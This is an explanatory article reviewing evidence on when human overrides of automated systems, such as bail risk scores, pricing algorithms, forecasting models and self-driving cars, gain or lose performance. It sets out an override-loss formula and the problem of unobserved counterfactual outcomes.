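# What performance is lost when people override a more capable system

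## What an override is and how its cost is calculated

An override is a person's replacement of an automated system's action or recommendation with their own. A judge overrides a risk score by releasing a defendant whose score calls for detention, and a test driver overrides a self-driving system by taking the wheel. Laws and company rules often give people this power even where the system does the task better on average. The rationale is that people may have information the system lacks, or can catch its mistakes. But people also sometimes replace a good decision with a worse one. Simple arithmetic can show whether an override helped or hurt, and how large the effect is over many cases, but it requires knowing the result the system would have reached if left alone, which is usually hard to find out.

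Here, an agent is any automated system whose action or recommendation a person can replace, such as a self-driving system, a chess engine, a risk score or an AI model. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the person had not overridden the agent.

### Rejecting advice, replacing an action, taking control

The mildest kind of override is rejecting advice from a system that only makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied such an arrangement in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring tool there, the Public Safety Assessment, recommends either cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit), and a judge decides.

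In other settings, the agent acts unless a person steps in to replace a single action. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, algorithms set the discounts, and category managers can overwrite them product by product. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these overrides made up about 7% of daily price observations and about 15% of revenue.

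A takeover goes further, because the person controls the system continuously for some time. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for self-driving cars, defines a test driver as a person in the driver's seat who can take over active physical control at any moment. It also distinguishes remote drivers, who take over by steering and braking from a distance, from remote assistants, who do not take over because they only provide information, advice or a revised goal to the vehicle.

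Takeovers are easy to confuse with disengagements, in which the driver or the system switches off a self-driving mode. California's former rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, limited the term to cases where a failure was detected or safe operation required switching off. Companies also reported precautionary and routine interventions, which the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives as one reason for replacing the reports. The number of disengagements is therefore a poor measure of how often a person prevented a problem.

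The EU's AI Act similarly lists the power to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of a high-risk system separately from the power to intervene in its operation or stop it, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

The kind of override determines how much is known about what would have happened without it. When a judge rejects a recommendation, the recommendation stays on file, so only the outcome of following it is unknown. When a person takes over from an agent, the actions the agent would have taken next are unknown too. People can also override an agent before it has produced anything. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from answering questions on its own. The players chose whether to do this without knowing what the AI would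 have answered. Gor and colleagues call this choice delegation, and distinguish it from adoption, which is the choice to accept or reject an answer already on the screen.

### Better than whom?

A team of a person and an AI can outperform the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of them is better. These are different claims, but people often take evidence for one as evidence for another. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguished them in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the spread of results, so that they could average studies with different scales. On average, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23.

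Two of the experiments they discuss show how this can happen. Both used the same interface and participant pool, with equally accurate AIs, and only the task differed.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Team against person | Team against AI | Team against the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points | −4 points |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points | +9 points |

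On the hotel reviews, people using the AI were 14 points more accurate than people alone, but four points less accurate than the AI alone. The bird task shows complementarity, meaning that the person and agent together do better than either alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds names for two less desirable cases: "impairment", in which the agent's help makes the person's decisions worse, and "automation", in which the agent should decide by itself.

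The performance lost to overriding is measured by comparing the person and agent together with the agent alone. When the agent is the stronger party, this is the same as comparing them with the better of the two. On that second comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues found an average loss of 0.54 in experiments where the agent was stronger and an average gain of 0.46 where people were stronger. They hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

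### The override loss

Suppose a person and an agent face a long run of cases. For each case, let A be the result if the agent's output stands and H the result if the person's output replaces it. The results can be answers, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or profits or injuries avoided. Let q be the share of cases the person overrides.

In every case that the person leaves alone, the team gets A, which is exactly what the agent would have got without any supervision. These cases cancel when one subtracts the team's average result from the agent's. Only the overridden cases remain, and in those the team gets H where the agent would have got A. So:

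override loss = q × (average A in the overridden cases − average H in the overridden cases)

A positive figure is a cost and a negative figure is a gain. The formula does not include the agent's or the person's average over all cases, so a person who is worse than the agent overall can still produce a gain by doing better in the cases where they step in.

Suppose an agent is right in 90% of cases, and a person who is right in 80% overrides it in 10% of cases. If the person picks those cases at random, both can be expected to be as accurate on them as they are overall, so the loss is 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.80), or one percentage point. If the person picks the cases another way, the loss can be different even though both average accuracies stay the same.

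| How the person picks cases | Agent right in overridden cases | Person right in overridden cases | Override loss | Team right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 90% | 80% | 1 point | 89% |
| Where the agent is weak | 55% | 75% | −2 points (a gain) | 92% |
| Where the agent is strong and the person weak | 92% | 70% | 2.2 points | 87.8% |

In the middle row, the person overrides the agent in 100 of 1,000 cases. The agent would have got 55 of those right and the person gets 75, so the team ends up with 20 more right answers than the agent alone. For this to happen, the agent must be right in nearly 94% of the cases the person leaves to it, which means the person has picked out cases where the agent is much less accurate.

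The example assumes that the person and the agent can both succeed in the same case. That is reasonable for driving, where both the system and the driver might have got through a junction safely, and for a person who reworks a case from scratch and sometimes reaches the agent's answer. The assumption fails when the person always substitutes a different answer and only one answer can be right, because the two success rates then cannot add up to more than 100%. With only two possible answers, they add up to exactly 100%, so an override improves accuracy only if the agent is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. That condition is hard to meet when the agent errs in only one case in ten overall.

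The averages in the formula are expected results, so a single bad outcome does not prove that an override was a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the agent turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on how well person and agent could be expected to do. In its hypothetical example, Avery and Blake can both tell perfectly when an AI is wrong and reject exactly its wrong answers, but their expected accuracy is 82% and 55%. Since they reject the same answers, the gap can only come from the answers they substitute. A useful override therefore requires both detecting the agent's error and having something better to offer.

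### How a weaker decider can be stronger where it counts

The usual reason is private information, relevant facts that the person has and the agent lacks. Zalando's category managers follow fashion trends that are hard to encode as data and can shift faster than the algorithm can track. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), a trial at a car spare-parts retailer, found that managers' overrides significantly reduced profitability overall, but that managers outperformed the tool on products in the growth stage of their life cycle. Abolishing all overrides because of the overall result would also remove the useful ones.

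Information counts as private only if the agent lacks it, and people can't always tell whether it does. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* examines "correlation neglect", in which a person treats the agent's advice and their own evidence as independent even though both draw on the same facts.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the most that overrides can add to accuracy is also limited to the share of cases where the agent is wrong and the person is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured this share on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer of lay participants was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9%, so choosing perfectly when to prefer the people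 would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The best rule they found, which compared the model's confidence with the people's, reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that was too small to distinguish from chance in their study. The rule did badly because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

As agents improve, the most that overrides can add to accuracy shrinks, while the amount that careless overriding can take away grows. If an agent is right in 99% of cases, overrides can add at most one percentage point.

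The agent's average accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well the team performs. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) observed that the agent's accuracy matters to the team only where the person accepts its output, so an agent might usefully give up accuracy elsewhere. They trained classifiers on this principle for a simulated user. On an artificial dataset, the team did better with the less accurate classifier. But on their four real datasets, which included credit risk and hospital mortality, the team's score on actual outcomes fell.

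### Stakes, handovers and later steps

The simple formula leaves out several things that matter in practice. Some mistakes do more harm than others, so A and H should be measured in harm or money wherever counting right answers would hide this difference. Preventing one disaster can outweigh many small losses. Transferring control also takes time and effort, and performance is unsteady at first, even when the person's judgement is better than the system's.

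Bansal and colleagues put both terms into one rule. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and doing the task oneself costs λ in effort. A person who is right with probability a should then accept the agent's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least

a − λ / (1 + β)

If β is 1 and λ is 0.5, even a person who never errs should accept an answer that is 75% likely to be right, because the expected gain from checking it doesn't exceed the effort. As the penalty for mistakes grows, the effort matters less and the threshold rises towards the person's own accuracy. The rule assumes that the person is equally accurate in every case, which is false when they have private information about some cases.

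An override can also change the situation the agent faces next. In driving, chess or a long computer task, A and H must therefore stand for the result of everything that follows, not just of the next move.

### The result that nobody sees

The formula requires the average of A in the cases where people overrode the agent's output. In court data this is known as the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where detaining a defendant prevents anyone from observing the behaviour that the risk score was supposed to predict.

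The gap is often one-sided. In the Dane County trial, judges saw the tool's recommendation in 948 cases and departed from it in 232, or about 24%. In 162 of these they gave a signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail, and the court could then observe whether the person missed a hearing or committed a new offence. In the other 70 they imposed cash bail against a recommendation of a signature bond, and how those people would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. (In a further group of cases the judge did not see the recommendation, and the two differed about 30% of the time. That is disagreement, but nobody was overriding anything.)

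Estimates of the missing outcomes based on released defendants with similar records can be wrong, because judges may have detained people for reasons that are not in the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as compounding the original problem of missing outcomes. Such private information can justify an override, but it also makes it harder to find out whether the override was justified.

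Researchers have three ways around this. One is simulation, in which engineers recreate the moment of a takeover in software and let the agent carry on, as self-driving companies do. The estimate is only as accurate as the simulated world, including how the other people in it react.

Another approach is to assign cases at random. Huelden and colleagues came close to measuring the override loss directly, because Zalando let them randomly block managers' price changes and observe how the algorithm's prices performed. Their first experiment covered 32,000 products and blocked only changes that a company metric predicted would do poorly, and profits rose. Their second covered 650,000 products and blocked all types of changes, and revenue fell with no significant effect on profit. The average effect on profit was near zero because some overrides were harmful and others were profitable.

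Because courts cannot easily let an algorithm decide for a random half of defendants, Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised whether the judge saw its recommendation. This lets us compare judges with and without advice, because the unknown share of defendants who would have behaved well on release is the same in both groups and cancels out. The method gives only upper and lower bounds on the tool's own performance, since judges in both groups imposed cash bail on some people whom the tool would have released. Even so, the bounds were enough to show that the tool alone made significantly more errors than the judges on missed hearings and new violent offences, chiefly by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. The premise that the system is more capable than the person therefore needs checking before anyone calculates the performance lost by overriding it.

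*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, faced the same legal limit and filled in the missing outcomes with an assumption that favoured the algorithm. It still found evidence for complementarity. Where an experiment is impossible, researchers can sometimes use variation that arises by chance. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used the near-random assignment of bail judges to defendants.

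The remaining way is to use tasks with known answers, so that a researcher can score the agent's output whether or not anyone acted on it. The questions used by Xu and colleagues and the trivia tournaments are both examples. Gor and colleagues estimated how many points each team would have scored with its AI teammates left active, and found that eight of nine teams did better by muting them. The teams obtained 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, although 73% of their mutings came later than ideal. Quiz results may understate what overrides can contribute where people have private information, because a quiz question gives the person and the agent much the same text, whereas a doctor or a judge may have met the person whose case it is.

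## How well people choose which decisions to override

Someone who is worse than the agent overall can still improve on its results by overriding it only where it is weak. Most of the evidence suggests that people choose these cases badly, though a minority choose them well. How well they choose depends largely on what they know that the agent doesn't, and on whether they find out when an override was wrong.

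### The average over 106 experiments

The review by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. Overall, teams of a person and an AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

The larger loss of 0.54, from experiments where the AI outperformed the person, is the relevant figure for overrides of a more capable system. In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On a task with right and wrong answers, such a team can score below its AI only if the person changes more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In the hotel-review experiment, where each review was either fake or genuine, the team scored four percentage points below the AI, so harmful overrides outnumbered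 useful ones by about four for every hundred reviews.

Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its output, made no significant difference, but the type of task did. Teams scored 0.27 below the better of the person and the AI working alone when people chose among fixed options, and 0.19 above when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the AI can fill in the routine parts of creative work, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two decisions.

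The review's average is a poor guide to any particular workplace, because almost all of the variation between results (97.7%) reflected real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. The newest experiments in the review appeared in June 2023, so every AI in it is several generations behind the current ones. Better AI outperforms people on more tasks, and the losses occurred on tasks of that kind, but people may also have become more used to working with AI. Later experiments have not clearly reversed the pattern. The researcher Alex Moehring, interviewed in MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), got disappointing results when he gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists.

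### Bail judges and their risk score

Angelova and colleagues measured how well bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city used information that their risk tool does not use. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions, and converts the total into a risk score from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for defendants with the top score for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges could also see the details of the charge, the defendant's address and a court officer's notes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

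A judge may override the tool because she disagrees with it about who is risky, or simply because she prefers to release more people. Disagreement about risk tests her skill at prediction, but a general preference for leniency does not. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

effect of a judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released − misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share, lowest scores first

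Misconduct here means missing a hearing or getting arrested for a new offence before the case ends. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have committed misconduct, the tool's rate is 15%, and the judge's discretion has raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points. If a judge is more lenient than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order, this difference is zero.

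The judge will have detained some of those 80 low-scoring defendants, so their outcomes are again missing. Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of judges to address this. The court runs around the clock, and a case goes to whichever judge is on shift, so all the judges face much the same mix of defendants. Some release nearly everyone below a given score and others release fewer. For defendants below that score, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. At that point no outcomes are missing, so the line gives the misconduct rate for everyone below the score. Repeating this for a range of scores gave them the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

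On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. Angelova and colleagues calculate that automated decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 offences or missed hearings a year.

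The misconduct rates make the result about random choice easier to believe. The rate was 15.9% among released defendants and an estimated 14.7% among all defendants, including those in jail. If both figures are right, the defendants the judges detained were on average less risky than those they released. The gap is hardly larger than the estimate's standard error, so it may not be real, but even a gap of zero would mean that the judges' detention choices contained no information about risk.

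Judges might worry more about violence than about missed hearings, even though the law in this city allows them to consider only average misconduct. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only arrests for violent offences, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. The weaker judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness, since the judges who beat the tool on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too. Angelova and colleagues also stopped the extended line at the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, and at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

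The result seems to conflict with the Dane County trial, where the tool alone made more errors than the judges, because the two studies measured performance differently. The Dane County researchers counted each needless recommendation of cash bail as an error, so a harsh tool did badly. Matching the release rates removes differences in harshness, so the comparison measures only who ranks defendants better. A tool can rank defendants well but set the threshold for release in the wrong place, and overrides that only move the threshold can then help.

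### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool, and not just by luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in one half predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

Judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool formed a weaker group, and everyone else formed a stronger one. The misconduct rate among defendants was 3.5 points above the tool's for the weaker judges and 1.5 points below it for the stronger judges. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 points less likely to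 be in the stronger group.

The remaining explanation was private information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the tool also uses, then estimated the misconduct rate if the judges had always followed these habits. The groups were nearly identical on this measure, but the stronger judges' actual decisions were better than their habits, while the weaker judges' were worse. Both groups were therefore overriding the tool using information it did not have, but only the stronger judges gained from doing so.

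The case files suggest what the weaker judges were reacting to. They were more reluctant than the stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which predicts risk well. They were also more willing to release people whose files carried an officer's warning, even though those warnings do help predict risk. They set money bail more often, which requires guessing what the defendant can afford, while the stronger judges more often required supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the stronger judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

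The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. After they saw a defendant who had been arrested for murder or another violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, with no detectable change in misconduct. The stronger judges' release rate barely changed. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the estimates for individual judges are noisy and the stronger group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the tool.

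Since both groups overrode equally often, the number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality. A later study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), supports this. It found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, so public pressure made the judges follow the tool more often without making them better at choosing when to override it.

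### The broken-leg argument

The classic defence of overriding a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. Overriding the formula is clearly sensible here, even if it predicts cinema visits better than the doctor does on ordinary evenings, because broken legs are too rare to have shaped the formula and one is enough to keep the professor at home.

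Meehl's book also reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical predictions did better than human ones. A later review of 136 studies of health and behaviour put their average advantage at 10%, according to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The broken-leg argument only works if people can tell which exceptions justify overriding the formula. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, so that the wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. The weaker bail judges fit this description, making exceptions over missing telephone numbers.

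A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unusually direct test. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with help from a tool that scores the risk from 1 to 20. After the tool went live in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw some scores that were too low or too high. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and checked whether the workers had noticed the errors.

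Workers could to a large extent tell which scores were too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, and for only 15% of the others. Some reports should have carried the label "mandatory screen-in", which means a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated these at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

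Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of reports that showed the mandatory label and 57% of those that showed it by mistake. The difference suggests they caught some of the mistaken labels, but they followed most of them. For scores below the highest, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

The workers' decisions changed when the tool arrived. Before then, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. They seem to have used the score while also checking it, rather than avoiding its errors by ignoring it.

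The workers were well placed to catch the tool's errors because they heard the call itself and could look up the family's records, so they could often find the correct figures when the tool had them wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. The glitch also differs from Meehl's broken-leg case, in which the doctor knew something that no version of the formula would include. Here the workers were recovering facts that the tool was meant to have. The benchmark was the corrected score, which only estimates the danger to a child.

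### Overrides in hiring and forecasting

Managers who hire staff have more private information than a call worker, because they meet the applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work but let managers hire against its recommendations. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse staff on average, when they should have ended up with better staff if they were mostly acting on good private information. Some exceptions may still have been right, but whatever managers learned from interviews did not make up for their mistakes.

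The evidence from business forecasting is more mixed. In many companies, software predicts the demand for each product and planners then adjust the figure. For *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests wishful thinking about sales.

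This pattern fits the broken-leg argument. A planner who doubles a forecast usually has a definite reason, such as a promotion the software has no record of, while one who changes it by 3% may just be tinkering. Whether companies should restrict adjustments also depends on how many good ones the restriction would block.

Hurricane forecasters have recently been working with an AI model that outperforms them. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (September 2026) compared Google DeepMind's model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center for the season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% five days ahead, and was about as accurate on storm strength. The centre's forecasters use AI models, but this did not bring their own track forecasts up to the best model's level.

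The averages don't show that the forecasters' adjustments did harm. Forecasters draw on several models, so the official track is not DeepMind's track with human corrections, and the averages don't isolate the cases where forecasters deliberately departed from it. Part of a season also contains only a few storms, and it was harder in June than in September to tell which model deserved the most trust. A researcher could fill this gap fairly easily, because a storm takes the same path whatever anyone predicts, by scoring both forecasts for every storm and checking whether the official one did better or worse as it moved further from DeepMind's.

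### Losing faith in a model after seeing it err

People reject better advice partly because they judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Dietvorst and colleagues showed this in five experiments with about 2,400 participants. In most of them, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done in their degree and early career. In the others, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data and was clearly better at both tasks.

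| Task | Model's correlation with the true result | People's correlation | Extra error in people's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of business students | 0.53 | 0.16 | 15–29% |
| Airline passengers by state | 0.92 | 0.69 | 90–97% |

The experiments began with a practice round. In four of the five, participants were randomly assigned to see the results of the model's forecasts, their own forecasts, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine a cash bonus. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform the human forecaster, yet this group was among the least likely to choose the model.

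This may be because seeing the model's errors lowered participants' stated confidence in it in all four of those experiments, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Participants also expected too much of the model. In one of the airline experiments, those with no practice expected it to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. Pride doesn't fully explain the effect, which also appeared when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, though people were then more willing to choose the model.

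Dietvorst now attributes some of this behaviour to a taste for risk. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, he and Soaham Bharti found that people accept the uneven quality of human forecasts because they want a chance at an exceptionally good one. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which participants thought the model was more likely than the human to give a perfect answer but still rejected it.

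Algorithm aversion explains why people override too often, but it doesn't directly explain why they override the wrong cases. Participants in these experiments chose once between the model and a person for all the forecasts that counted. The bail judges decided case by case, and they could have gotten better results by overriding the tool just as often but in different cases.

People may consider blame as well as accuracy when deciding whether to override a recommendation. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. In Albright's interpretation, a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases a defendant on official advice can presumably point to that advice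 if things go wrong, unlike a judge who overrides it.

### When nobody finds out that the override was wrong

Even a person with no bias against machines may never discover that a machine is better than they are. *Is your machine better than you?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) uses a mathematical model of a decision-maker who supervises a machine, such as a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The doctor makes the best choice she can for each patient and updates her trust in the machine whenever she learns whether it was right. But if the machine recommends a biopsy and she decides against it, there is no result to compare with the machine's advice.

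Too little trust in a machine's alarms can last longer than too much trust, because doctors don't see biopsy results for the alarms they override. Suppose a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of cancer is at least 10%, and a doctor believes that an alarm means a 5% chance when the truth is 20%. She overrides every alarm that her own examination doesn't support, and never learns from experience that she is wrong. A doctor who believes 20% when the truth is 5% orders the biopsies, sees most of them come back negative and corrects herself.

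A doctor who accepts a machine's all-clear orders no biopsy and so learns nothing about whether it was right, whereas a doctor who overrides it gets a result. Evidence is lost when no one acts, so an override loses it only by cancelling an action. Similarly, bail judges see how the defendants they release behave, but not how those they detain would have behaved. They therefore learn much more from experience about the dangers of leniency than about the harm done by excessive caution.

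De Véricourt and Gurkan proved that such learning failures are possible and worked out when they occur, but did not measure how common they are. Their result means that frequent overriding alone does not prove prejudice against machines. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both work, adds that persistent overriding can reinforce the biased learning.

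If missing feedback is part of the problem, people should do better when they get some. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) checked this in the 74 papers reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical experiment gave participants a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any feedback on results. In those ten, teams beat the better of the person and the AI by an average of 0.12, compared with an average shortfall of 0.17 without feedback. Neither average was clearly different from zero, so the evidence for a difference is tentative.

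The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output. Teams then gained 0.30 with feedback and lost 0.31 without it. This may be why explanations made no difference overall in the earlier finding, since an explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and people need to see some results before they know which explanations to trust. But only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment assigned feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

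Feedback seems to have opposite effects in these two bodies of work, since it led Dietvorst and colleagues' participants to make worse choices. This may be because people who must accept or reject a model wholesale after 10 or 15 examples learn mainly that it makes mistakes, while people who decide case by case can learn where it makes them, which they need to know to override it well. In three experiments with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that people came to agree more with the better-performing AI over time, provided that the task gave them informative signals.

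### Better agents and less attention

An agent's quality can also affect whether people look for its mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua begins with a model of a recruiter who can either rely on a machine's signal about a candidate or make an effort that reveals the truth. A correct decision has a payoff of 1, and making the effort subtracts C, which is less than one half. The recruiter makes the effort only when, given the signal, the chance that the candidate is good is between C and 1 − C. Otherwise the signal seems clear enough, and they follow it.

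Suppose half of the candidates are good and C is 0.2. If the machine is useless, the recruiter checks every candidate and is always right. If the machine would be right 75% of the time by itself, its signal in this model makes the recruiter at least 80% sure in 40% of cases, and they stop checking those. About one in ten of the unchecked decisions is wrong, so errors rise from zero to 4% of all decisions. A better machine can therefore make the combined decisions worse, although a perfect one brings errors back to zero.

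Dell'Acqua's model generously assumes that a person who makes an effort is never wrong. Under this assumption, algorithm aversion is harmless and sometimes useful, because underrating the machine only leads people to check it more. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption excludes cases where the machine is more accurate than an attentive but overconfident person. Such cases are usual when people override a more capable system, so the model can't be used to determine whether more attention would help there.

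The experiment did not depend on that assumption. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and to pick candidates on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's true ability. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect algorithm, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or none. The recruiters knew how accurate their algorithm was. They first reviewed four applications without help and eight with the algorithm, learning after each whether they had been right. The remaining 32 counted towards the results, and accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

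Recruiters given an algorithm that was 85% accurate made less accurate decisions than those given one that was 75% accurate. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to select whomever the algorithm recommended. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm also got better at working with it over time. These effects came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker algorithm's advice. With a perfect algorithm, however, they were less accurate than novices because they relied more on their own judgment.

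Inattention alone cannot explain why the better algorithm led to worse decisions. A recruiter who copied the 85% algorithm every time would have been right about 85% of the time. The group with the weaker algorithm did better, so either its members improved on their algorithm's 75% accuracy enough to exceed 85%, or the recruiters with the stronger algorithm overrode it and lowered their accuracy. In the second case, they would have done better to pay no attention and copy every answer. Collins raises this possibility in the title of his commentary, *Human-AI collaboration*, where he asks whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. A half-attentive person may be the worst supervisor, since they still replace some of the system's answers but don't study the case closely enough to know which are wrong.

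## What self-driving cars would have done without the test driver

A self-driving car records its surroundings in enough detail for engineers to estimate what it would have done if the test driver had not taken over. These estimates suggest that most takeovers are unnecessary and that a few prevent collisions. At least one takeover injured someone the car would probably have missed on its own.

### Replaying a takeover

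*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, replays its test drivers' takeovers in simulation. The engineers start the simulation with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the driver stepped in, and feed the driving software the sensor data that the car recorded. They use the software version that the car was running at the time, because later versions were improved using lessons from the same incidents. The simulated car then drives on for a few seconds, and the engineers count a contact only if its path overlaps at any point with the recorded positions of other road users.

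An overlap in the simulation does not prove that there would have been a collision, because other people might have reacted differently if the car had behaved differently. Suppose a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the test driver sees that the pedestrian does not mean to cross, takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never has to brake. In the simulation the Waymo keeps slowing, so the recorded track of the car behind runs through it.

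In such cases the engineers replace the recorded track with a model of human behaviour. The modelled driver, cyclist or pedestrian reacts after a delay, then brakes or swerves within the limits of what people can do. Waymo calibrated these models on data from real collisions and near-collisions, and it uses different models for different road users, such as heavy trucks and cyclists. If the car and the other road user still touch in the simulation, the engineers count a contact, however gentle, and estimate its severity from the type of object, the speed and the angle of impact.

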